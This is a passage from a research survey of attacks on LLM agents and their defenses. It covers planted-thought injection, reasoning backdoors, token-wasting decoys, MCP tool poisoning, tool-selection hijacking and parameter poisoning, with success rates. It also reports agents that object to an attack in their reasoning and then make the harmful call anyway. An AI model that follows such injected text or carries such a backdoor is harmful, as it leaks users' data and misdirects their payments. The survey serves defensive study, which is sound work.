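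Adding the harmless request raised the average success rate from 41.9% to 76.4%. These rates exclude runs with malformed output, and adding the request also made those runs rarer. Llama 3.1, for example, produced valid output in 51% of runs with the harmful request alone and in 89% with both. As a share of all runs, average success rose from about 27% to about 69%, so the published comparison understates the effect.

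The attack works better when the harmless request calls for a tool that the agent has. When the tool was missing, the average success rate was 47.0%, only five points above the harmful request alone, and both Llama models resisted slightly better than before. Putting the harmless request first in the text raised the success rate by about 13 points compared with putting it second.

Nakash and colleagues think that ReAct agents judge safety mainly while writing a thought, and rarely reconsider an action once a thought names it. They suggest that training on ReAct transcripts may teach a model to follow every thought with the matching action. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o-mini carried out the harmful request in 9.3% of runs when it wrote its own thoughts and in 95.4% when the researchers planted one, so its resistance came almost entirely from not forming the plan. The researchers also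 saw agents hesitate or even object in a thought and then make the harmful call anyway.

This explanation fits GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral better than the Llama models. When a planted thought named only the harmful action, the Llama models took that action in just under 80% of runs, less often than when they wrote their own thoughts after a harmless request. The often-quoted figure of over 95% on every model applies only to attacks that combined the planted thought with the harmless request. A planted thought that mentioned only the sum still led to the harmful action in 93% of runs on average. Having started to obey the attacker's text therefore seems to make the harmful action more likely, whether or not a thought names it.

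The study also tested defenses. In one, a second model read each thought and judged whether it was safe to proceed. This cut the success rate of a strong version of the attack to between 2% and 13%, so the plan was visible to a reader who looked for it. The checker also objected to 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. Another checker, which looked only for hesitation, raised no false alarms but lowered the success rate on GPT-4o-mini only from 65.5% to 62.0%. On most of the models, then, agents that obeyed the attack had rarely written down any doubt.

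The newest models in the study date from 2024, and later reasoning models do sometimes reconsider. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that read 22 planted examples meant to make it answer 42 to every multiplication problem. In its reasoning, the model considered answering 42, noted that its instructions were to ignore the block containing the examples, and reached the correct product, 3,498.

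Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found something similar on a larger scale. They counted how often material from an injected instruction appeared in the reasoning of open models. When R1-Qwen-14B could reason for up to 16,000 tokens, this happened in more than 80% of cases. Yet across the 12 models tested, longer reasoning generally made the final answers more resistant to injection. In these models, unlike the older ReAct agents, the second factor can be well below 1. Neither experiment used the two-request attack, so neither gives a current success rate for it.

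### Backdoors in the reasoning

A foot-in-the-door attack has to win the agent over each time, whereas an attacker has to plant a backdoor only once.

Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, planted a backdoor without altering the model. They changed some of the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt, adding a trigger (a few odd characters or a rare phrase) to the question and an extra step to the working that led to a wrong answer. In the arithmetic version, that step multiplied the result by 2.1. The model still answered questions without the trigger about as well as before. When a question contained the trigger, the model wrote out its normal working, added the extra step and gave the wrong answer.

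Across six sets of reasoning problems, the attack succeeded on average in 76.6% of cases on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Earlier attacks that tampered with the examples without adding a reasoning step never succeeded in more than 18.3% of cases. The false step appears to matter because it connects a correct calculation to a wrong answer, and a capable model has difficulty learning that jump from a few examples that lack the step.

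Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of reasoning backdoors, repeats the concern. But the conclusion rests on four models from three or more years ago, which is weak evidence for a general rule. GPT-4 may have been better at picking up patterns from examples, which is related to reasoning but not the same ability. The attacker also needs a lot of access, to both the examples and the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a dishonest seller of ready-made prompts, or someone who intercepts the user's prompt on its way to the model.

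*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) pointed out that a backdoor has more possible targets in an agent than in a model that only answers questions. In such a model it can only make the answers wrong, but in an agent it could corrupt one of many intermediate steps and leave the final result looking normal. The trigger can also be in different places. For a backdoored invoice assistant, it might be in the manager's request or in an email, and a stranger who sent that email could activate a behavior that someone else had planted. The paper reports that every form of the attack it tried was effective on two collections of agent tasks, AgentInstruct and ToolBench.

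Where the attacker plants a backdoor seems to affect how often its trigger persists. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared attacks on an agent's planning, memory and tools. With a GPT-based agent, the trigger persisted in about 44% of planning attacks, 60% of tool attacks and 78% of memory attacks.

### Detecting a hijacked chain

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal a backdoor. When the model reconsiders the evidence and reverses its conclusion, it may be correcting a real mistake or following the backdoor.

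*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that reason about images. The attacker trains the model on pictures that carry a visual mark, such as a small logo, and pairs each one with reasoning that starts correctly and then turns toward the attacker's answer. The trained model reasons normally about pictures without the mark. If it is shown a marked picture of a stop sign, it may identify the sign and then reason its way to a different answer.

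Their detector, InertiaGuard, uses the fact that an honest change of answer tends to come with uncertainty. A model that is really reconsidering could continue its text in many ways, whereas a planted turn comes out almost word for word as trained. The detector pauses after each sentence and prompts the model for its current answer, which gives a probability p(o) for each option o. For a stretch of reasoning from sentence i to sentence j, it calculates

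BI(i, j) = Hᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ = Σₒ pⱼ(o) log( pⱼ(o) / pᵢ(o) )

H is the sum of the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, where entropy measures how undecided the model was about what to write next. B measures how much the model's answer changed. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between H and B "belief inertia", and a low value is suspicious.

Suppose there are two options, and the model goes from 95% confidence in one to 95% confidence in the other. B is about 2.65. If the 20 tokens in between have an average entropy of 0.5, H is 10 and belief inertia is about 7.35. If their average entropy is 0.05, H is 1 and belief inertia is about −1.65.

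The value can't fall below zero in an idealized model that meets two assumptions. The first is that the model's belief before a stretch of text is the average of the beliefs that all possible continuations would produce, weighted by their probability. A continuation with probability q then can't move the answer by more than −log q. The second is that the model always writes its most likely next token, which keeps −log q at or below H. Real models don't meet the first assumption exactly, so the detector sets its threshold from 50 clean examples of the same model's reasoning. It also checks only stretches that depend on the image, which it identifies by replacing the image with a black frame. This avoids false alarms from harmless steps that the model writes with high confidence, such as arithmetic.

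The researchers tested four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They measured the detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random hijacked chain as more suspicious than a random clean one. The average was 0.993 on the two sets of questions closest to the backdoor's training and 0.979 on two less similar sets. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector caught 97% of successful hijacks on the closer sets and 90% on the less similar ones. A separate model given the reasoning and the picture caught about 91% and 35%, respectively.

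Zhang and colleagues then designed attacks against their own detector. The best one spread the change of answer over several small nudges instead of one turn. It still succeeded in 80% of attempts, and the detector caught 78% of the successful ones. Detection was also weaker when the model had to produce its own answer instead of picking from a list.

These are strong results for a narrow setting. The defender needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many customers of commercial models don't have, and none of the tested models was larger than 32 billion parameters. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one picture in a thousand carried a trigger, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct alarm. The models were also tested on answering questions about pictures, not on acting as agents. A detector for agents could treat the choice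 of tool as the answer and look for a sudden change in it, but someone would have to test whether the same pattern holds.

### Distraction and delay

Some inputs interfere with reasoning but contain no request for a particular action. The simplest are irrelevant sentences. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three sentences to math problems: general financial advice, a fact about cats, or a question suggesting a wrong number. A person would ignore all three. The researchers found the sentences by attacking a weaker model, then tried them on reasoning models, a method they call CatAttack.

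On 225 problems, the error rate of DeepSeek R1 rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences produced a wrong answer. This way of counting could account for nearly the whole increase, because three independent tries at an unmodified problem, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%.

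The results for single sentences are a better guide, and they show smaller increases. The three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. Doubling an error rate of 1.5% adds only about three wrong answers out of 225 problems. Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, but the multiplier for that sentence appears to be 1.0. Irrelevant text may well cause some mistakes, but this experiment is weak evidence of how many.

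CatAttack also made some responses longer. Their length at least doubled in about 16% of cases for R1, 33% for the smaller model, 10% for OpenAI's o1 and 6% for o3-mini. Some of these increases would happen without the attack, since a model's reasoning varies in length from one run to the next.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes an attack designed to waste a model's reasoning without changing its answer. The researchers put a laborious but innocent-looking problem into a web page or file that the model would read. The model worked on this decoy, then answered the user's question, usually without mentioning the decoy. The user sees a normal answer, but whoever pays for the tokens gets a larger bill.

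The largest reported increase is 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. The ratio is that high largely because the questions were easy. o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens per question without the attack and about 7,440 with it. On FreshQA, which has harder factual questions, it went from about 570 to 7,150, a 13-fold increase. The decoy added roughly the same number of tokens in both cases, so that number is more informative than the ratio.

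Answers mostly stayed correct, but on murder-mystery puzzles, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's fell from 60% to 50%.

Kumar and colleagues later added coding agents to the study. They hid decoys in project documentation, source code and skill files, which hold instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skill files worked best, multiplying reasoning tokens by 4.3 in Codex, 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. The agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoys, so reasoning tokens measure only part of the extra output. When the decoy was in source code, Claude Code's reasoning grew by only about 10%, but its total output more than doubled.

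Newer models used more reasoning tokens under the same attack. GPT-5 used about 3,600 per question, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, its reasoning would cost about 20 cents a question. That would be a small expense for one user but a large one for a free service that answers millions of questions from a popular poisoned page.

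Three commercial and open filters for prompt injection flagged none of the decoys, presumably because a math puzzle contains nothing that looks malicious. Having another model paraphrase the page first reduced reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but it cut accuracy from 60% to 40–50%. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample. A hard limit on reasoning would cap the bill, but the model might run out of tokens before answering.

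An attacker with access to a model's training can produce a similar effect with a backdoor. In *BadThink* (2025), an unusual turn of phrase in the prompt made the model reason about five times as long on competition math problems. The attack was designed to leave the model's final answers unchanged.

### Whether more reasoning protects

If agents go wrong because they don't reconsider, giving them more time to think might help. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini by increasing only the amount of reasoning. They didn't train the models against the attacks or warn them what form an attack would take.

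In one group of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In another test, the model used a web page to answer a factual question, and the attacker had inserted instructions in the page to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate usually fell toward zero on the math problems and reached zero in most versions of the web test.

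Zaremba and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like these, which have clear rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows but doesn't supply a missing one, and they don't claim that it teaches a model to tell instructions from data. They found little evidence of a benefit where the rules were ambiguous, as with some requests for information that can be used for good or ill. The web test is only indirect evidence about agents, because its attacker was trying to get a word into the answer rather than trigger a tool call.

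At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs. This doesn't contradict the main result, because raising the setting gives the model more time on every problem, while an unusually long run at a fixed setting may mean that the model is stuck. The researchers called this "nerd sniping" and warned that attackers could cause it on purpose. They also found text that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. The same text worked less well on o1-preview.

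Wu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens. To test injection, they put an unrelated instruction in the data and used the prompt to tell the model to ignore such instructions. Longer reasoning generally helped here too. QwQ-32B ignored the instruction about 35% of the time with the smallest allowance and 75% with the largest.

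The benefit reversed when the reasoning itself could do harm. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out. For agents, the more important case is a model that calls tools while it is still reasoning. Later reasoning can correct a bad thought, but it can't take back an email that the agent has already sent. If every token carries at least a small chance p of starting a harmful call, the chance of at least one such call in L tokens is at least

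1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

which approaches 1 as L grows. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models that they could call tools in their reasoning. The share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe call fell from 100% with 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. A constant risk of about one in 57,000 per token would produce that drop.

This result is preliminary because the tools were simulated and the models had not been trained to use tools this way. The starting figure of 100% may also be weak evidence of safety, since a tool call barely fits in 100 tokens. The argument is still sound as a warning about agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, as most now do.

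| Task | Models | Effect of more reasoning | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem with a block of text to ignore | o1-preview, o1-mini | Attack success usually fell toward zero | Zaremba and colleagues |
| Question answered from a web page with planted instructions | o1 series | Attack success fell to zero in most settings | Zaremba and colleagues |
| Unrelated instruction in the data, final answer judged | Open models, 7B to 32B | Resistance generally rose, from about 35% to 75% for QwQ-32B | Wu and colleagues |
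| Secret in the prompt, reasoning visible to the attacker | The same | Resistance fell, by about 60 points for R1-Qwen-14B | Wu and colleagues |
| Unsafe tool calls made during reasoning | Open models with simulated tools | Resistance fell, from 100% to about 87% for Phi-4-reasoning | Wu and colleagues |

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the model is already robust and when the attacked input resembles its training data. If that is right, training against attacks and reasoning at length work better together than either does alone. It would also explain why a long chain of thought does little for a weak model.

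The helpful results all come from tasks in which the model had an instruction to recognize and a rule for ignoring it, so they don't apply to a tool return that is merely false. An operator who raises the reasoning allowance to resist injection also lets an OverThink decoy use up more reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the allowance from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text, so that a web page's content can't determine how long the model thinks about it.

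## Tool descriptions that steer which tool is chosen

An agent chooses which tool to call largely by reading descriptions written by the tools' suppliers. An attacker who supplies a tool can therefore influence the agent's next action before the agent has observed anything. Someone first has to add the tool to the agent or to a library that the agent searches. The attacker's text then becomes part of C, the tool specification, which the model reads at every step.

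### Two stages of choice

An agent with five tools can read all five descriptions. If it has thousands, they may not fit in the model's input, so developers add a search stage. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out how this works. Each tool has an entry in a library, with its name, a description and the details needed to call it. In the first stage, retrieval, one encoder turns the user's task q into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each entry d. The system then makes a shortlist of the k entries most similar to the task:

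Dₖ = the k entries d with the highest sim( E₁(q), E₂(d) )

In the second stage, selection, the language model reads the task and the shortlisted names and descriptions, and picks one tool. A tool's overall chance is the product of the two stages:

P(chosen) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen | shortlisted)

The supplier writes the text that determines both factors. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), developers most often use names, descriptions and parameter schemas to guide a model's choice of tool. Neither stage checks whether a description is true.

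### Getting a malicious tool chosen

Shi and colleagues' attack, ToolHijacker, adds a single malicious entry to the library. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as questions about the weather, but not how users will phrase their requests. The attacker can't see the other entries, the retriever, the model or the length of the shortlist, and can't send test queries to the system.

The researchers tested two versions of the attack on eight models. They used two tool libraries, with seven target tasks in each library and 100 phrasings of each task. In MetaTool, which has 199 tools, the models chose the malicious tool in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and version. In ToolBench, which has 9,650 tools, they chose it in 70% to 96% of cases. Without an attack, GPT-4o almost always picked a suitable tool.

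Retrieval gave little protection, even in the larger library. One version of the entry reached a shortlist of five in 95% of ToolBench cases, and GPT-4o chose it in 85%. When the entry was on the list, GPT-4o therefore chose it about nine times in ten. Retrieval worked better against cruder attacks. Handwritten commands to pick a particular tool succeeded in at most 32% of cases on GPT-4o, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the retriever rarely shortlisting them. A bare command doesn't resemble a user's question, so a search for tools that match the question is unlikely to return it.

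Entries prepared with a Llama model also worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unlike Hofer and colleagues' injected text, which didn't transfer to GPT-5. The difference may come from the attack or from the age of the models, since every model in the ToolHijacker study is now at least two generations old. The study counted an attack as successful when the model named the malicious tool, so it measured how often the tool would be chosen, not any resulting damage.

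A malicious entry doesn't have to contain a command. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used entries that were valid in form and made the tool sound like the best option. They ran ReAct agents in ten simulated workplaces and gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 personal details, with instructions in the system prompt not to disclose them. The attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools in the targeted setting, but neither in the untargeted setting.

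| Model | Targeted | Untargeted | Targeted, through MCP | Untargeted, through MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 85.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 88.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 81.1% | 20.3% |

The paper's headline success rates of 81% to 95% cover only the targeted setting without MCP. The attacker's knowledge made a large difference, especially for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. Much simpler malicious entries also succeeded in 72% to 90% of targeted cases, so knowing the task seems to have mattered more than refining the text.

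Once an agent called the malicious tool, it nearly always handed over the personal details, despite the system prompt. In the targeted setting without MCP, the three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Of the two prompt-based defenses that Mo and colleagues describe as nearly useless against this attack, one had some effect. A warning in the system prompt about suspicious tools did little in the targeted setting, but it cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 83% to 61% on Gemma and from 23% to 11% on GPT-4o-mini. The description is fair for the other defense, which rewrote the user's request, because the attack is in the tool description and not in the request.

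There is no sharp line between this attack and ordinary marketing, since honest suppliers also write their descriptions to get agents to pick their tools. The tool is malicious because of what it does with the data, and its description doesn't have to reveal that.

### A tool that changed after approval

A malicious tool can also do harm without the agent choosing it. *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in an MCP tool's description, where the model sees them but the user usually doesn't. The researchers connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a trusted server for sending email and to a malicious server whose only visible function was adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about the email tool, and Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when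 the user had named a different recipient.

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) extended the attack by changing a tool's description after the user had approved it. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server whose tool returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user installed and approved it. The second time the malicious server started, it supplied a different description that instructed the agent how to send WhatsApp messages. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and included whatever chat history it had already loaded.

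The agent never called the fact tool. The data left through WhatsApp, which the user trusted and had authorized to send messages, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have prevented the leak.

The user had approved each tool separately, and each approval was reasonable given what the user could see. The fact tool had no access to messages, and the WhatsApp tool was genuine. But the agent reads all the descriptions together, so each one can affect how it uses the other tools. A user who approves 20 tools makes 20 decisions, but one tool's description can influence the use of another in 380 pairs (20 × 19, where order matters). The server also later replaced the description the user had approved, and MCP clients at the time didn't tell users about such changes.

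Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box identified the recipient only by phone number, which few people would check, and showed only the start of the message unless the user scrolled sideways.

Invariant Labs also got an agent to leak the user's WhatsApp contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a message that contained instructions. This was slightly harder, and the researchers suggest that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they come from a company that sells protection against them and include no success rates.

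### Tools that insert themselves into a workflow

A malicious tool can be presented as an aid to a trusted tool rather than a replacement for it. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studied tools described as preparing another tool's input or checking its output. In the invoice example, such a tool might be described as validating bank details. The assistant would call it between the directory lookup and the transfer, give it the supplier's account number, and then pay whatever account the tool returned.

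Such a tool can harvest data by taking it as a parameter, or pollute data by returning an altered version. One of the researchers' test tools was described as validating financial data, but it raised each stock price by 10%. Another was described as converting company names into the ticker symbols that a financial news tool requires. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini used this converter even though the model could already supply the symbols itself.

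Li and colleagues built an automatic tester, Chord, which creates a malicious companion for a real tool and checks whether an agent uses it. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 they could set up without complex outside systems or paid accounts. Chord got a companion into the workflow of 50 of these tools (75%), harvested data from 48 and polluted the data of 45.

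Of all 66 tools in the study, 72% were open to harvesting and 68% to polluting, though the introduction mistakenly gives these as shares of the hijacked tools. Among the 50 hijacked tools, the shares were 96% and 90%, so almost any tool that came to be used alongside a malicious one was also exposed to theft or tampering.

A tool counted as exposed if at least one of five attempts succeeded with the companion placed either before or after it. This is a lenient test, but most of the successes were repeatable. For the median hijacked tool, a companion placed before it succeeded in all five attempts, and one placed after it succeeded in three (LangChain) or four (LlamaIndex). The exposed tools have no bug that their developers could fix, because the weakness is in how the agent decides what to call.

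The main tests used GPT-4o, where companion tools placed before the target succeeded 75% of the time. The rate was lower on two other models, at 58% on gpt-oss-120b and 26% on Llama 4 Scout. The researchers think weaker models fail to infer that one tool's output should feed into another. Llama 4 Scout also made many malformed calls, which explain part of its low rate.

Four existing defenses had little effect on a sample of ten tools. They lowered the hijacking rate for companions placed before the target from 78% to between 60% and 77%, and didn't reduce harvesting at all. These defenses mostly look for out-of-place instructions or unneeded data, but a validation tool that requests the data it supposedly validates looks normal. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of both frameworks.

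### A benchmark for the whole process

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, released by Zhang, Li and colleagues in October 2025, compares attacks at different stages of tool use. It combines 65 user tasks, 304 harmless tools and 405 malicious ones into about 2,000 cases. The tools actually run, and success depends on the resulting state of the environment, as in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

They sort the attacks into three stages. At the planning stage, a tool's name may imitate another tool's, or its description may praise the tool or contain instructions. When the agent calls the tool, the tool may request information it doesn't need. At the response stage, its output may pose as a message from the user, report a false error with instructions for fixing it, or direct the agent to another tool. Retrieved documents may also contain instructions. Including combinations of these, they tested 12 attack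 types, nine of which appear below.

| Stage | Attack | Mean of ten models | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instruction in a description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 2.6% |
| Call | Request for unneeded information | 76.5% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Response | Output posing as the user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 91.8% |
| Response | False error | 39.2% | 1.3% | 64.9% |
| Response | Instruction in retrieved data | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
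| Several | Instruction in a description, then output posing as the user | 56.1% | 55.1% | 95.4% |
| Several | Referral to another tool that requests unneeded information | 53.8% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Several | Self-praise, then a request for unneeded information | 42.5% | 86.3% | 5.0% |
| Several | Imitated name, then a false error | 14.6% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

The average across all models and attack types was 40.35%. That figure weights all attacks equally, though some are much more serious than others. In the benchmark's example of unneeded information, a tool for looking up national parks requests the name of the language model calling it. Revealing that name is much less harmful than having a file altered.

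GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool outputs disguised as user messages, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also followed descriptions more often than outputs, while the other seven models followed outputs more often. This pattern would be expected if developers had trained GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to rank system messages above tool outputs. Such training would help protect a model from a hostile email but make it more likely to follow a hostile tool description. The benchmark didn't test this explanation, but it fits Invariant Labs' experience.

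Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 is an exception. It completed 84% of user tasks under attack, close to the best result, but the attack success rate against it was 37%, which was below average.

Results from newer models weaken the rule further. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests overall, and rates by model ranged from 0.4% on Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% on Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote that the attack was a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, much as Nakash and colleagues had seen older ReAct agents do.

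The successful attacks varied in how much harm they did. In about 65% of them, the evidence of success was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. Secret data verifiably reached the attacker's server in 12% of the successful cases, or roughly 3% of all tests.

The choice of framework made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was between 23% and 26% in nine frameworks, and an inspection of the code found no deliberate defense against tool poisoning in any of them. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

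### Safeguards for descriptions

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of MCP threats, points out that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is unchanged since the user approved it. Pinning adds this check. The client stores a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and refuses to use the tool if the current description's hash doesn't match. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its first notice, and its scanner MCP-Scan supports it and also checks the descriptions themselves, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defenses.

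The case for pinning rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack as Invariant Labs staged it, because the harmful text arrived after approval. It doesn't protect against a tool entry that is malicious from the start, as in ToolHijacker and the attractive-metadata attack. A remote server can also change what a tool does without changing its pinned description.

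Honest suppliers sometimes need to change their tools too, so a client that pins descriptions needs a way to accept updates. Willison argued in April 2025 that clients should show users the initial descriptions and alert them to any change. *ETDI* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which suppliers sign each version of a definition and the client asks for approval again whenever the content changes, even if the version number doesn't. Re-approval depends on the user reading the new text and recognizing the danger. It also has the same weakness as the first approval, because the user sees only one tool at a time.

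Signed registries address impersonation because a signature ties a tool to its publisher, but a dishonest or compromised publisher can still sign a harmful tool. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote a validly signed tool for reading text from scanned documents. A hidden routine in the tool kept data from earlier calls and added it to a later request to a server that the tool had permission to contact. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts where a tool can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server but missed this leak in all three trials of each of its seven configurations. The malicious part of this tool was in its code rather than its description, but a publisher can sign a harmful description too.

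MCP sets no maximum length for tool descriptions, and a long one has room to hide instructions. A length limit might make descriptions easier for a person to review. But ToolHijacker's entries were about as short as those of ordinary tools, so a limit that stopped them would also block honest suppliers and discourage the detailed descriptions that Anthropic recommends.

Scanning the text for suspicious patterns catches some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Nineteen of the scenarios placed the hostile content outside the main description field, which probably explains many of the misses. *MindGuard* (2025) instead inspects the model's decision for signs that an unrelated tool's description influenced it. This includes cases where the agent picks the right tool but fills in a wrong value.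 Shaikh and Montaruli put MindGuard's precision at 94% to 99%, but the method needs access to the model's internals.

Pydantic AI, one of the tested frameworks, refuses to load two tools with the same name, a simple check that unintentionally serves as a defense. Its attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for most of the others.

A description can't influence an agent that never loads it, so disconnecting unneeded servers should also help. Li and colleagues tested an automatic version of this, a filter that removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the user's request. The filter only reduced the success rate of companions placed before their target from 78% to 67%, presumably because a tool that claims to help with the task looks relevant.

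## Wrong values in an otherwise correct tool call

An agent can ignore every hidden instruction, choose the right tool and still cause harm by filling in a wrong value. In parameter poisoning, the attacker leaves the intended tool call in place but gets a false value into one of its parameters. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this attack succeeded in 93% of cases against one undefended agent, and that several defenses designed for hidden instructions reduced that rate only modestly.

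### The right payment to the wrong account

In the invoice example, suppose an outsider puts a different account number into the supplier's email. The payee directory still holds the correct number, and the outsider can't change it. But the assistant has read both numbers, and it copies the wrong one into the transfer.

| Part of the call | Intended transfer | Poisoned transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Transfer | Transfer |
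| Amount | $1,240, from the email | $1,240, from the email |
| Reference | Invoice number, from the email | Invoice number, from the email |
| Recipient | Account number from the payee directory | Account number from the email |

In the notation used earlier, the tool fₜ is the same in both columns, and only one of the values in vₜ differs. This is parameter poisoning whether the email tells the assistant to use the new number or merely states it, because the attack changes a value and not the action.

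A check for unexpected actions passes the poisoned transfer, since the manager did ask for a transfer. A schema check passes it too, because both account numbers have the right form. Comparing the whole sequence of tool calls doesn't help either. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history, while in the attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email.

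Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested an action check on 200 attacks that put wrong values into emails, calendar events, files and database queries. The check compared the tool with the action the user had requested, and it let all 200 through because the attacks were designed not to change the action. The result does not measure how often agents fall for these attacks, but it does confirm that developers need to know where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, likewise notes that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its parameters come from untrusted values.

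### Which source may settle which fact

Important tool calls can't exclude all outside text, since the invoice email has to supply the amount. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient.

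A monitor that makes one decision for the whole call, based on whether any value came from an untrusted source, treats the honest call and the attack the same. The body comes from the page in both cases, so the result doesn't change when the page also supplies the recipient. The monitor must block both calls or allow both, and either way it gets one wrong. Fan and colleagues' monitor, PACT, avoids this problem by giving each parameter a role, such as destination, command or content, and setting a separate trust requirement for each role.

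Wang and colleagues also make the requirement depend on the user's task. Let r be a source, such as an email or a directory record, and let f be a fact that a parameter depends on. (This f is a fact, unlike the tool fₜ in the earlier formula.) For a task T, they define source authority as

A_T(r, f) = 1 if r may settle f in task T, and 0 otherwise

For the manager's request, the relation might look like this:

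| Fact | Invoice email | Payee directory |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoice is due | 1 | 0 |
| The amount due | 1 | 0 |
| The supplier's account number | 0 | 1 |

The email can be a trusted source for some values and not others, and which ones can depend on the task. If the manager had asked the assistant to draft a note listing the bank details in the email, the email would be the right source for the account number.

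A value needs evidence as well as an authorized source. Let E be the passages that support a fact. The acceptance rule is

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

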